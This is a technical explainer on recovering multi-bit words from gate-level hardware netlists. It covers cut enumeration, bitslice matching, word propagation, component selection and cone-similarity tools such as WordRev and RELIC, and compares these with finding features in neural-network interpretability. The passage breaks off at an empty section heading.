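# Recovering words from gate-level circuits compared with grouping neurons into features

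## Words in hardware and features in neural networks

Word recovery is a task in hardware reverse engineering, which means finding out how a chip works without its design files. A chip carries each bit of a number on a separate wire, and the engineer must work out which wires together carry one number. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the computation inside trained neural networks, has a similar task. A network consists of many small numerical units, called neurons, most of which are hard to interpret individually. Researchers look for combinations of neurons that represent something recognisable, such as a language or a day of the week, and call these combinations features.

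*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, 77 of them on analyzing circuits whose gates and wires the engineer already knows. The reasons for doing such work are often mundane. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on hardware reverse engineering, mentions supply-chain audits, drivers for undocumented peripherals and second sources for discontinued parts.

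### One line of code becomes a circuit

Chip designers write in a hardware description language, which looks like programming code but describes circuitry. Here is one line in Verilog, a common language of this kind:

```
always @(posedge clk) r <= s ? b : a;
```

Suppose that `a`, `b` and `r` each have four bits and `s` has one. At every tick of the clock, `r` takes the value of `b` if `s` is 1 and the value of `a` if `s` is 0, and holds it until the next tick. A word is an ordered group of bits that the designer treats as one value, so `a`, `b` and `r` are 4-bit words. The word `r` is also a register because it stores its value. The selector `s` is a control signal, a single wire that affects many bits at once. Other common control signals are enables, which let a register change, and resets. The order of the bits in a word determines their place values, here 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the bits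 0011 represent 3 when read in one direction and 12 in the other.

A synthesis program translates this code into circuitry. Yosys, an open-source example, does this in steps, and YosysHQ's *Internal cell library* documents the parts it uses. Yosys first turns our line into a word-level multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs, and a word-level block of storage. Each has a width setting, here 4. A later step replaces them with four single-bit multiplexers and four flip-flops, which each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. None of these single-bit parts has a width setting. Further steps replace them with cells that a chip factory can make. A multiplexer may then become a few logic gates, the elementary circuits that compute functions such as AND, OR and NOT.

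The result is a netlist, a list of gates and flip-flops and the wires that join them. If we number the wires arbitrarily, the example might look like this, with one line for the next value of each flip-flop:

```
n14 <= (n5 AND n2) OR (NOT n5 AND n9)
n11 <= (n5 AND n8) OR (NOT n5 AND n1)
n13 <= (n5 AND n3) OR (NOT n5 AND n10)
n12 <= (n5 AND n6) OR (NOT n5 AND n4)
```

The names are gone, and so is any record that four of these wires made up `r` or that one of them was its lowest bit. Larger designs also lose the boundaries between the modules that designers divide a chip into. YosysHQ's *Working with hierarchy* describes the Yosys command "flatten", which replaces each module with its contents. Synthesis programs can keep some of this information. YosysHQ's *Technology mapping* lists an experimental option meant to preserve names by matching the optimised circuit against the original, but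 this doesn't help someone who has reconstructed a netlist from photographs of a chip's layers.

The netlist preserves all of the circuit's behaviour. It specifies what each gate computes and where each wire goes. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a correct netlist is already a cycle-exact model of the chip, so anyone who has it can simulate the circuit and get the right output at every clock cycle. The engineer lacks only a description of what the circuit does at a level a person can follow.

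### How much of the line comes back

In this small case, we can recover a good deal by hand. We start at the input of a flip-flop and trace all the logic behind it back to other flip-flops or the chip's inputs. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, call this region a logic cone, also known as a fan-in cone. The cone behind n14 begins at wires n5, n2 and n9. The other three cones have the same shape, with n5 in the same role, so n5 must be the selector. When n5 is 0, the circuit passes the values on n9, n1, n10 and n4, so these wires make up `a` and the other four make up `b`. We also learn which bits of `a`, `b` and `r` go together.

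The bit order does not come back. Four bits have 24 possible orders, and any of them, applied to all three words alike, describes exactly the same circuit. Rao and Sisco (2024), in *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, make this point about registers whose bits update independently, and contrast them with a 3-bit counter:

```
r0 <= NOT r0
r1 <= r0 XOR r1
r2 <= (r0 AND r1) XOR r2
```

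Here `r1` depends on `r0`, and `r2` depends on both, so only one order respects the dependencies. Rao and Sisco draw an arrow for each dependency and sort the flip-flops so that all the arrows point the same way. For a plain register like ours, the order can be recovered only from the surrounding circuit, if at all. If `r` feeds an adder, for example, carries run from low bits to high ones, so a low input bit can affect many output bits and the top one only a few. According to Karadağ and colleagues, several recovery methods use this cue.

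Real netlists are harder to analyse. Even the small crossbar circuit in the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues has 2,072 cells, 188 of them flip-flops, and a modern chip has millions of gates. Optimisation also makes the cones of a word's bits less alike. If the designer had fixed the top bit of `b` at zero, that bit's multiplexer would need only an AND gate and the inverted selector, and its cone would no longer look like the other three. YosysHQ warns against this kind of replacement at the word level, since many later steps in Yosys rely on intact multiplexers, but nothing prevents it at the gate level. Cones also overlap, because one gate can feed several registers.

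Part of any chip does not consist of words. In *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) separate the datapath, where the circuitry repeats for each bit of a word, from the control logic, which has no obvious structure. Most methods deal with the datapath because its repetition makes it easy to find. They caution that a high share of correctly identified gates may overstate a method's success, because the control logic is a small part of the gate count but probably holds more of the information.

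### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another, and the numbers in that list are its activations. In the simplest kind of layer, neuron *i* has the activation

h_i = f(w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + b_i)

where the x's are the layer's inputs, the w's are weights, b_i is a constant and f is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and constants by adjusting them, little by little, until the network does its task well. In this report's sense a neuron is one position in the list of activations, taken after f.

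As with a netlist, the complete mechanism can be inspected. A researcher who has the weights can run the network on any input and record every activation. The difficulty is again in describing what the mechanism does. Ideally each neuron would stand for one thing, but many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quotes a well-known illustration of the ideal, an image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the colour red, another to a left-facing curve and another to a dog's snout.

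An invented layer with two neurons shows why a researcher might then give up on interpreting single neurons. In this layer, French text produces the activations (2, 1) and computer code produces (1, 2). Both neurons are active for either input, and a value of 2 on the first neuron could mean French, or code at double strength. If h_1 and h_2 are the two activations, 2h_1 − h_2 equals 3 for French and 0 for code, and 2h_2 − h_1 equals 0 for French and 3 for code. If a text contains both, the activations add up to (3, 3) and each formula still gives 3.

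Such a weighted combination of neurons is a direction, an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. Here the arrow is (2, −1). A single neuron is the special case in which the arrow lies along an axis. A feature, in the basic sense, is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The example contains two, French and code. In the simplest account, each feature has one direction, but researchers dispute whether that holds for all features. The essay quotes the ideal case to question how far this account goes. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, complicates the account further.

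Describing a layer by features is worthwhile only if the description is simpler or more useful than the raw activations. A person can check and reason about "The text is French, so the next word is probably French", but can learn almost nothing from a complete list of several thousand activations. An engineer prefers `s ? b : a` to thirteen gates for much the same reason.

### The task in common

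In both fields, researchers start with many small units and an exact account of how they interact, and look for the larger units in which the computation is best described. They have to work out which small units belong together, how those units are ordered or arranged, and how to check the answer.

A hardware engineer can normally assign each flip-flop to one register. In the invented layer, both neurons belong to both features, with different weights, so sorting the neurons into separate groups would recover neither feature. The engineer can also use the shape of the cones as evidence. In the 4-bit example, a cone starts from three wires, and two bits of a word can be recognized because their cones have the same shape. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input, so all the cones have the same shape and differ only in the sizes of their weights.

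In hardware, arrangement mostly means bit order. For features, it can mean the weights in a direction or, when a feature needs several directions, the shape its values form in the space those directions span.

Hardware's clearest advantage over neural networks is in checking results, although checking can still be difficult. If the original names are available, researchers can use them as an answer key. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), a study of a phone chip, built a reference from symbols that the synthesis program had left in the test circuits, and scored the recovered groups by normalized mutual information, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Without those names, researchers can rebuild the design code and prove mathematically that it behaves like the netlist. *RTLREX* (2026), a framework for recovering design code, notes that such proofs can be hard to get because conventional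 checkers have trouble with circuits that contain many multiplications.

A proof of equivalence also leaves a gap, because a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist passes it. Efe and colleagues therefore add a measure of compression,

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the answer) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

and count a design as recovered only if the proof succeeds and R is above 60%. Our four-bit example has thirteen gates when the bits share one inverter. The line `s ? b : a` has no Boolean operators by this count, so R is 100%.

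Even together, the two tests do not identify the designer's own words. Rao and Sisco grouped flip-flops by shared enable signals and compared the results with the source code of 13 circuits. In a divider circuit, the method merged two 32-bit registers and a 1-bit register into one 65-bit register. The circuit's behaviour did not change, so they count the merger as a possible improvement in organisation. That seems fair if the aim is compact code, but it's a mistake for someone who wants to know what the divider's numbers are, and we can't decide between the two views from the netlist alone. Azriel and colleagues observe that the field has no formal definition of its problem and that, after decades of work, nobody has settled what it would mean to fully understand a chip.

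Neural networks come with no list of correct features to check proposed ones against, except for small networks that researchers have built around known features. A language model's features arise during training, and nobody specifies them beforehand. Researchers therefore have to judge a proposed feature by other means, such as changing its strength and seeing whether the output changes as they predicted.

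### The analogy so far

Interpretability researchers have for some time drawn on reverse engineering, mainly of software. Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In this analogy, a neuron or a feature direction corresponds to a variable.

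In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. The similarities they found are mostly in method. Reverse engineers look for motifs, patterns that rarely occur outside one context. For example, floating-point multiplication in image-handling code strongly suggests decompression. Reverse engineers also start from inputs and outputs and work inwards. They switch between static analysis (reading the code) and dynamic analysis (watching it run), much as an interpretability researcher can study either weights or activations. Nanda was surprised that they rarely try to recover a whole program. Experts make educated guesses and examine only the part that matters to them. Nanda left open whether this approach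 would also work for neural networks.

The notes also record one "big disanalogy". Finding a neural network's representations, the form in which it holds information, takes a lot of work. In software, an analyst mostly cares about how the program represents its inputs, and those formats are standard and easy to recognise.

This difference is real, but it concerns software. Hardware appears in the notes only as a physical object that an attacker can precisely deprive of power or time, and netlists do not appear at all. Zhou and colleagues argue that netlists differ in kind from software, because a compiled program keeps the meaning of its instructions while synthesis erases word-level operations and hierarchy. If they are right, the engineer with a netlist is closer to the interpretability researcher than Yona's software analyst is, since the engineer and the researcher must both find the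 units before they can read any values. The engineer still has one advantage, because the bits of a datapath word, once grouped and ordered, usually represent a number in ordinary binary, and activations have no such convention.

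## Finding repeated bit-level functions and spreading words through a circuit

We could pick out the words in the 4-bit example because the same small function appeared four times with the same selector. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, describe a tool that looks for this kind of repetition across a whole chip. They assume the analyst has the netlist and a datasheet describing the chip's purpose and pins, but no design code. Their main concern was hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits secretly added to a design.

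The tool first searches the netlist for small functions that designs commonly repeat. It joins matching copies into multi-bit components and treats the wires entering and leaving those components as its first words. It then follows these words through neighbouring gates to find more. The analysis is static, so the tool never runs the chip on realistic inputs.

### Cutting out small functions

A bitslice is a small one-output function that a circuit repeats for each bit of a word operation. A typical example is the carry function of a full adder, the circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers. The carry function takes a bit *a* from one number, a bit *b* from the other and the carry *c* from the previous column, and outputs 1 when at least two of the three are 1. Its formula is ab + bc + ca, where multiplication means AND and addition means OR.

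A synthesis program can build this function in many ways. Here is one with four gates:

```
g1 = a AND b
g2 = a OR b
g3 = g2 AND c
g4 = g1 OR g3
```

Another version uses only NAND gates, so a search for one particular arrangement of gates would miss it. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore compare groups of gates by what they compute, regardless of how the gates are arranged. To do this, they need to know where a possible slice begins, which the netlist doesn't mark.

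Their solution is to try every starting place within a size limit. A cut of a gate is a set of wires behind it whose values together fix the gate's output. A cut is k-feasible if it contains at most k wires. The tool finds the cuts by working forward from the chip's inputs. For each gate it takes one cut from every input, merges them, and keeps the result if it has no more than k wires. It also keeps the trivial cut, which consists of the gate's own output. In 2006 Chatterjee, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Factor Cuts*, wrote this rule for a gate n with inputs n₁ and n₂ as

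Φ(n) = {{n}} ∪ {u ∪ v : u ∈ Φ(n₁), v ∈ Φ(n₂), |u ∪ v| ≤ k}

where Φ(n) is the set of cuts of n. In our example, g1 has two cuts, {g1} and {a, b}, and g3 has three, {g3}, {g2, c} and {a, b, c}. Merging them in pairs gives six sets. Two of these contain {a, b, c} plus a wire that adds nothing, so we can drop them. With the trivial cut, five remain:

| Cut of g4 | g4 as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
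| {g4} | g4 |
| {g1, g3} | g1 + g3 |
| {g1, g2, c} | g1 + g2·c |
| {a, b, g3} | a·b + g3 |
| {a, b, c} | ab + bc + ca |

Only the last cut reveals the carry. The NAND version has different internal wires, but it also has the cut {a, b, c} with the same function.

The tool then sorts all the cuts into classes, putting two cuts in the same class if reordering their inputs makes their functions identical. The third and fourth rows of the table are such a pair, since each is a product of two wires plus a third wire. Without this step, whether two slices matched would depend on their wire names, which are arbitrary in a netlist. Some classes match an entry in a library of known slices, such as the carry or the 2-to-1 multiplexer. The tool can still collect the members of unidentified classes for a person to look at.

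The carry function is the same under all six orderings of its inputs *a*, *b* and *c*. A match therefore shows that g4 computes a carry, but not which of its inputs is the carry from the previous column. For a multiplexer, sa + (NOT s)b, a match does identify the selector, because any reordering that puts *s* in the place of a data input changes the function.

This matching is exact. In the earlier example where the designer fixed the top bit of `b` at zero, the top output bit's function is only (NOT s)a. That puts it in a different class from the other three bits, so the tool would recover a 3-bit multiplexer.

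### Why six inputs

The tool lists all cuts of up to six wires. Subramanyan and colleagues found an average of 15 to 35 cuts per gate, and far more when they raised the limit. At that rate, their largest ordinary test circuit, with 14,291 gates, has about 214,000 to 500,000 cuts.

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the number of cuts of size k in a network of n gates can grow as n to the power k, and the standard method of listing them becomes impractical beyond six or seven inputs. On a multiplier circuit with 2,369 nodes, the standard method listed 279,197 cuts in 0.82 seconds with a limit of six inputs, and 3.2 million in 126 seconds with a limit of nine. The 3.2 million is an undercount, because the researchers allowed at most 2,000 cuts per node and 44% of the nodes exceeded that limit.

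The six-input limit keeps the computation manageable, and better algorithms can raise it. *BddCut* presents a method that represents sets of cuts symbolically and can enumerate all cuts up to size 10. Six inputs are still enough for many useful functions. A full adder's slice has three inputs, and one bit of a 4-to-1 multiplexer has six, four for data and two for selection. One bit of an 8-to-1 multiplexer has eleven, which is too many, but the tool can often assemble it afterwards by fusing smaller multiplexers that feed one another.

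### From slices to the first words

A netlist contains many isolated gates that happen to compute a carry or a multiplexer. The tool uses two rules, based on how matching slices connect, to find the ones that belong together.

One rule groups slices that share a signal. The tool groups all the slices that match the 2-to-1 multiplexer and have the same selector. In the 4-bit example, the four slices share the selector n5, so they form a 4-bit multiplexer. Synthesis often copies a signal that has to reach many gates, so the tool uses a quick structural check to recognise two wires as the same selector when they always carry the same value.

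The other rule looks for slices in which the output of one is an input of the next. In a simple adder, the carry from each column feeds the column after it:

```
c1 = carry(a0, b0, c0)
c2 = carry(a1, b1, c1)
c3 = carry(a2, b2, c2)
```

The wires c1 and c2 link the three slices into a chain. They also determine which input of each slice is the incoming carry, which matching alone had not done. The same rule finds parity trees, circuits that test whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. But the rule depends on how synthesis built the adder. Fast adders often lack this simple chain because they compute several carries in parallel.

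Once the tool has a component, it reads words from the component's inputs and outputs. The 4-bit multiplexer yields the same three words that we found by hand, one from each set of data inputs and one from the outputs. The circuit handles the bits in each word at the same time and in the same way, so the designer probably thought of them as one value. This inference can be wrong. If two 8-bit registers happen to load new values under the same condition, their sixteen multiplexer slices share a selector and the tool groups them together. Rao and Sisco had the same problem when their method merged the divider's registers.

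### Carrying a word across gates

Many words in a chip do not connect directly to an adder or a recognisable multiplexer. The tool finds some of them by propagation. If it has identified a set of wires as a word, and the circuit can copy that word onto another set of wires, the second set is probably a word too.

The earlier conference version of the tool, described in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, propagated words across gates with identical structure. In the RISC FPU, a floating-point unit that does arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, it started with 758 words and found 2,461 more this way. The 2013 journal version replaced this with a method that tests what the gates do. This method came from WordRev, a related tool that finds its first words by grouping wires whose input logic looks alike.

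Consider a selector with two 3-bit inputs, u and v, a 3-bit output w and a control wire c. Subramanyan and colleagues use a circuit like this as their example. Suppose that each bit is one inverting multiplexer cell, which computes

w_i = NOT((u_i AND NOT c) OR (v_i AND c))

so that w is the inverse of u when c is 0 and the inverse of v when c is 1. The tool already knows that u is a word and wants to know where it goes.

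It first proposes candidate words by taking all the gates that the wires of u feed and grouping their outputs by gate type and by the input, or port, that the wire enters. Here u_1, u_2 and u_3 each enter an inverting multiplexer at the same port, so the outputs w_1, w_2 and w_3 become a candidate word.

The tool then looks for control wires by tracing back a few levels of logic from each wire in the candidate word and keeping only the wires that it reaches from all of them. It reaches u_1, v_1 and c from w_1, and u_2, v_2 and c from w_2. The third bit is similar. Only c is common to all three, so c is the only candidate control wire.

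The tool then checks the guess by simulation. An ordinary simulation would have to try each possible value of u separately, and a 32-bit word has more than four billion, so the tool uses five signal values instead of two. These are 0; 1; D, which stands for a bit of the word that could be either 0 or 1; not-D, its inverse; and X, a value about which nothing is known. D AND 1 is D, because ANDing a bit with 1 leaves it unchanged. D AND 0 and X AND 0 are both 0, because an AND gate with a 0 input always outputs 0. NOT X is still X.

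In the check, the tool sets every bit of u to D and tries 0 and 1 on the control wire. All other inputs, including v, get X. With c at 0, each bit works out as follows:

```
u_i AND NOT c   =  D AND 1  =  D
v_i AND c       =  X AND 0  =  0
w_i             =  NOT(D OR 0)  =  not-D
```

All three outputs are not-D, so the tool records that u propagates to w, inverted, when c is 0. If it leaves the selector unknown, the result is different:

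```
u_i AND NOT c   =  D AND X  =  X
v_i AND c       =  X AND X  =  X
w_i             =  NOT(X OR X)  =  X
```

Now u does not appear in the output, so the check fails. In the real circuit, w always carries one of the two inverted words, but X cannot represent "one or the other", so the tool has to find the control wires before it simulates. Setting c to 1 also fails when the tool starts from u, because the selector then blocks u and passes v, but it succeeds when the tool starts from v.

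In larger circuits, all the bits may share several wires. The tool tries every combination of three such wires, with all eight settings of each combination, so ten candidate wires require 120 × 8 = 960 short simulations. It can miss a word that passes through only when four separate wires have the right values. After a success, the tool repeats the process from the new word. It also works backwards by guessing which of the wires feeding a known word form another word, then checking whether that word's value reaches the known one.

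Propagation can spread errors as well as words. If the tool has merged two 8-bit registers into one 16-bit word, and both halves pass through selectors of the same type with the same control, the check succeeds and the tool gains a second merged word. The check as Subramanyan and colleagues describe it also has a weakness, because it gives every bit of the starting word the same symbol, D. An AND gate that combines two different bits therefore evaluates to D AND D, which is D, and looks like a wire that copies one bit.

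The results mostly lack bit order. An adder's carry chain reveals the order of bits in the words around it, but a shared selector acts on all its bits in the same way, so it gives no order. Subramanyan and colleagues could not determine the order of the bits in memories. They could determine it for only some registers, by propagating ordered words from an adder and checking whether one reached the register.

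Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues note in their slides for *Template-based Circuit Understanding* that most methods of this type do not find the right order of the bits. The paper treats order as a separate problem. The analyst supplies unordered words and a guess at the operation, such as addition, and a solver searches for a bit order and a setting of the control wires under which the circuit performs that operation on every possible input. A single 8-bit word has 40,320 possible orders, so the search needs considerable pruning.

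### Choosing among overlapping components

Besides its routines for adders and multiplexers, the 2013 tool has one that extracts the logic between known words and compares it with a library of larger components. Others look for registers, small memories, shift registers and counters. To find counters, the tool uses the pattern of dependencies that gave us the bit order of the 3-bit counter, then proves that the bits toggle as a counter's should and share enable and reset conditions.

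These routines work independently, so they often include the same gates in their results. For example, a memory contains multiplexers that choose which stored word to read, and the tool finds them both as multiplexers and as part of the memory. In one test design, an 8051 microcontroller with 8,164 gates, the tool produced 9,392 components, more than an analyst would want to sort through by hand.

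Subramanyan and colleagues leave the choice to an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas and whole-number variables. Each component i gets a variable x_i, which is 1 if the final description includes the component and 0 if it does not. For every gate that several components claim, say components 3, 8 and 20, there is a constraint

x_3 + x_8 + x_20 ≤ 1

so at most one of them can keep it. If S_i is the number of elements in component i, the program then looks for the choice that makes

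Σ x_i S_i

as large as possible. An alternative version sets a target for the number of elements covered and looks for the fewest components that reach it.

This first formulation is too rigid because it must keep or drop each component whole. If a 5-bit multiplexer shares two slices with a memory, the program can keep the multiplexer or the memory but not both, even though the multiplexer's other three slices conflict with nothing. The researchers therefore gave each slice of a divisible component its own variable, and added one variable for the gates that all the slices share, such as an inverter on the selector. The program can then keep the whole memory and a 3-bit multiplexer. The researchers also required at least two slices per component, to avoid producing many single-bit components. Coverage rose in all eight test designs, by 0.5 to 11.8 percentage points, but the descriptions usually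 grew longer. The description of the RISC FPU grew from 333 components to 497.

The program is based on the assumptions that each gate belongs in only one place in the design and that the best description covers the most elements, but either can be false. Synthesis saves area by sharing gates between parts of a circuit, so the designer's own description may include the same gate twice. The program must keep or drop each counter or memory whole, so one shared gate can exclude an entire counter. In the 16-bit MIPS-like processor, the tool found 27 counters and 276 registers before the selection. The final description has no counters and one register, though coverage fell by only about one percentage point. Some of the lost components were surely duplicates or parts of larger ones, but an analyst might have wanted others. Subramanyan and colleagues check the lists from before and after the selection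 when they search for trojans, because the selection can remove a component that would help reveal one.

The constraint applies to gates, so a word can still connect to several components. For example, the output of an adder may be the input of a multiplexer. The same constraint would be a much stronger assumption for neurons, because features can share neurons, as the French and code features do in the two-neuron layer.

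### Results on eight designs and a system-on-chip

The researchers tested the tool on eight circuits, five of them from OpenCores, a public collection of hardware designs. The table gives the number of components before and after the selection, and the share of gates that the remaining components cover.

| Design | Gates | Components found | Components kept | Gates covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
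| On-chip router | 896 | 393 | 98 | 64% |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 342 | 78 | 45% |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 677 | 118 | 62% |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 957 | 181 | 61% |
| ae18 processor | 3,466 | 1,289 | 171 | 65% |
| 16-bit MIPS-like processor | 6,986 | 2,743 | 49 | 93% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 9,392 | 350 | 76% |
| RISC FPU | 14,291 | 6,063 | 497 | 73% |

No design took much more than three minutes on a single server. The processor at 93% is the easiest case, with much of its circuitry in memories that repeat the same structure many times. Its final description has 49 components for almost 7,000 gates.

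In the RISC FPU, the final list includes 37 adders and subtractors, 140 multiplexers, 59 decoders (circuits that turn a binary code into a signal on one of several wires), 40 registers and 10 parity trees. It also includes seven shift registers, two counters and a register file of 32 words with 32 bits each. The largest group, 158 "gating functions", is less impressive. In these, a common signal switches the bits of a word on or off, usually through one AND or OR gate per bit.

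The researchers also tested the tool on a harder case, a commercial-style system-on-chip (a single chip with several processors and controllers) that they call BigSoC for confidentiality. It has 375,090 combinational elements, meaning gates and other parts without storage, and 34,318 storage cells. Removing buffers, delays and pairs of inverters, which do not change the logic, left 168,730 combinational elements. The components the tool found cover 68% of these, or about 115,000 gates.

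The searches for counters and shift registers did not finish on the complete chip, so the researchers divided it into the seven cores listed in the datasheet. Each core had its own reset input, and they assigned storage cells to cores by tracing which reset signal reached them. Only 176 gates ended up in more than one core, and about 5% of gates ended up in none. Coverage of the individual cores ranged from 62% for the ARM processor core to 88% for a video controller. The researchers had written a special routine for one structure of more than 12,000 gates because they expected a video controller to contain it, so the 88% is a poor guide to what the tool would find in an unfamiliar design. They wrote no such routine for the ARM core. The whole analysis took a little more than two hours.

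### Coverage and correct words

A gate is covered if it belongs to some component in the tool's output. Coverage gives some evidence of correctness at the level of single functions. When the tool labels a slice as a multiplexer, the logic between the cut and the output computes a multiplexer for every combination of inputs. The checks on counters, decoders and memories are also proofs about the circuit.

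Coverage does not measure whether the tool has grouped the right slices together. For the two 8-bit registers with the same load condition, the tool can describe the selectors as one 16-bit multiplexer or as two 8-bit ones, and it covers the same gates in both cases. It would also cover the same gates with two 8-bit multiplexers that each mixed three bits of one register with five of the other. Two unrelated AND gates with a common input have the form of a gating function on a 2-bit word. Because the selection accepts components with only two slices, such coincidences can raise coverage without recovering anything the designer intended.

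A better test would compare the recovered words with the names in the original code. That code is public for the five OpenCores designs, but Subramanyan and colleagues report only coverage, component counts, running time and memory use. We don't know how many of the 2,461 propagated words in the earlier version were real words, or how many real words the tool missed. Outside confirmation is also uncommon in this field. Karadağ and colleagues tried all 30 sets of code or data published with the 187 papers they studied, and could reproduce the key results of only seven papers.

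### Why control logic escapes

The tool does worst on the voting machine and, among the other designs, on small ones with a lot of irregular control logic. Control logic decides what the chip does next, for example which screen the voting machine should show after a key press. Each of its signals usually has its own function, so the aggregation rules find no matching signals to group. Many of these functions also exceed the six-input limit. Without a group, there are no first words for propagation to start from. The tool also misses some regular circuits, such as comparators, which test whether one number is larger than another. They have repeated slices but no clean pattern of connections between them.

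Azriel and colleagues worry that most of the information lies in the uncovered logic. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that an analyst can learn a lot without covering everything. In the router, two of the counters marked the front and back of a queue, which helped explain the unidentified logic around them. Subramanyan and colleagues also planted trojans in two designs. The one in the voting machine added 56 gates and nine storage cells, and after a secret sequence of seven key presses it gave all later votes to a chosen candidate. The sequence detector is control logic, but the trojan has to interfere with a word to change a vote. The tool's output showed this interference as an extra register and two extra multiplexers, which replaced the number of the pressed button with a stored one.

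The researchers think an analyst would probably have noticed this in a design with so few multiplexers. That is plausible, but they knew what they had planted and did not test whether anyone else would notice it. The analyst would still have had to work out by hand which sequence the detector was built to detect.

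## Grouping wires whose input logic looks alike

The 2013 tool by Subramanyan and colleagues finds its first words by recognising a carry chain or a shared selector, but many words have neither. Another approach is to compare the logic that feeds each wire, called its fan-in cone. A designer who writes `r <= s ? b : a` applies the same operation to every bit, so the bits' fan-in cones should be similar. This should hold even for operations that are not in any library of known functions.

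### WordRev's grouping step

*WordRev* (Li, Gascón and colleagues, 2013) aims to derive word-level structure automatically from a netlist. It groups wires whose fan-in cones are equivalent in structure or function. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) describes WordRev as an influential early technique of this kind.

To compare cones by structure, a program can walk back from each wire and write down what it meets. For one output of the 4-bit multiplexer, the list is:

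```
OR, AND, wire, wire, AND, NOT, wire, wire
```

The other three outputs give the same list, so the program puts all four in one group. The comparison is fast because the program only checks whether lists are identical.

Geist, Meade and colleagues explain in *RELIC-FUN* that WordRev compares cones by function. It sorts small cuts into classes by what they compute, as the 2013 tool does.

A match of either kind gives only a candidate word, because a processor may contain hundreds of multiplexer bits with identical lists, most of which belong to different words. According to Azriel and colleagues, WordRev tests its candidates by propagating them forwards and backwards through the circuit, then checks that the resulting groups still have identical structure.

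Li and colleagues tried WordRev on several open-source designs and on a system-on-chip with about 400,000 cells from IBM's 12SOI manufacturing process. This may be the chip that Subramanyan and colleagues call BigSoC, since the two teams overlap and BigSoC has about 409,000 gates and storage cells. There is little evidence that the words were correct. Meade, Shamsi and colleagues note in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (2018) that the WordRev team compared the recovered structures by hand, and that the number of words varied between netlists. Under one synthesis setting, WordRev propagated only four bits of the 6-bit words.

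### A counter's bits do not match

A 4-bit counter shows why real members of a word can have different cones. It extends the 3-bit counter by one line:

```
r0 <= NOT r0
r1 <= r0 XOR r1
r2 <= (r0 AND r1) XOR r2
r3 <= (r0 AND r1 AND r2) XOR r3
```

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so XORing a bit with the AND of all the lower bits flips it when they are all 1. An odometer digit likewise turns over when the digits to its right are all 9. The designer wrote one operation, `r <= r + 1`, but bit 0 needs only an inverter, and the cones for bits 0 to 3 start from one, two, three and four flip-flops. No two cones have the same structure or compute the same function, so a strict comparison of complete cones produces four 1-bit words.

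Adders have the same problem. The lowest bit of a 32-bit sum depends on two input bits, and the highest depends on all 64. Whenever an operation carries information from one bit to the next, its output bits depend on different numbers of input bits.

Comparing only the last gate before each flip-flop helps a little. Bits 1, 2 and 3 then match, because each one's last gate XORs the bit itself with one other wire. But they also match every other XOR of that form on the chip, and bit 0 is still left out. The 2013 tool avoids this problem with a separate counter routine, but an analyst would need such a routine for every operation of this kind.

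### Partial similarity and the choice of depth

A program can measure how similar two cones are instead of requiring an exact match. Meade, Jin and colleagues introduced such a score in 2016, with a tool called RELIC, in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*. They wanted to find control logic and assumed that a control register resembles few others, but the score can also group bits into words.

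RELIC first rewrites the circuit in terms of AND, OR and inversion, and merges neighbouring gates where it can. It then scores how similar two gates are. Gates of different types score 0. For gates of the same type, RELIC pairs as many inputs of one gate as possible with similar inputs of the other, and divides the number of pairs by the larger gate's number of inputs. Two inputs count as similar if their own score, computed in the same way one level further back, reaches a threshold. The user chooses how many levels to go back. At the last level, the score is the smaller number of inputs divided by the larger.

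In this form, the upper bits of the counter are:

```
r2 <= (r0 AND r1 AND NOT r2) OR (NOT(r0 AND r1) AND r2)
r3 <= (r0 AND r1 AND r2 AND NOT r3) OR (NOT(r0 AND r1 AND r2) AND r3)
```

One level back from the OR gates, the left-hand AND gates have three and four inputs, so they score 0.75. The right-hand ones have two inputs each and score 1. With a threshold of 0.7, both pairs count, and bits 2 and 3 score 2/2. With a threshold of 0.8, only the second pair counts, and the score falls to 1/2. Bit 1 scores 1/2 against either of them at both thresholds, and bit 0, which has no OR gate, scores 0. So a small change in the user's chosen threshold determines whether bits 2 and 3 are grouped together, and neither threshold recovers the whole counter.

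The depth of the comparison matters just as much. Going back too few levels misses differences between unrelated wires, while going back too many takes in circuitry that has nothing to do with the word. In the RELIC tests, an 8051 microcontroller had such large cones that the researchers had to use a smaller depth. Many pairs of registers then scored higher than they should have, so the researchers raised a threshold to compensate. They could judge the result because they knew the right answer, which someone with an unknown chip would not. Xu and Pagliarini consider the dependence on such hand-set parameters the main limitation of RELIC and its successors. Azriel and colleagues make the same complaint, and report that fastRELIC, a faster version, identified control registers with accuracy ranging from 24% to 100% on designs of about 4,000 to 50,000 gates.

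### Optimisation and shared gates

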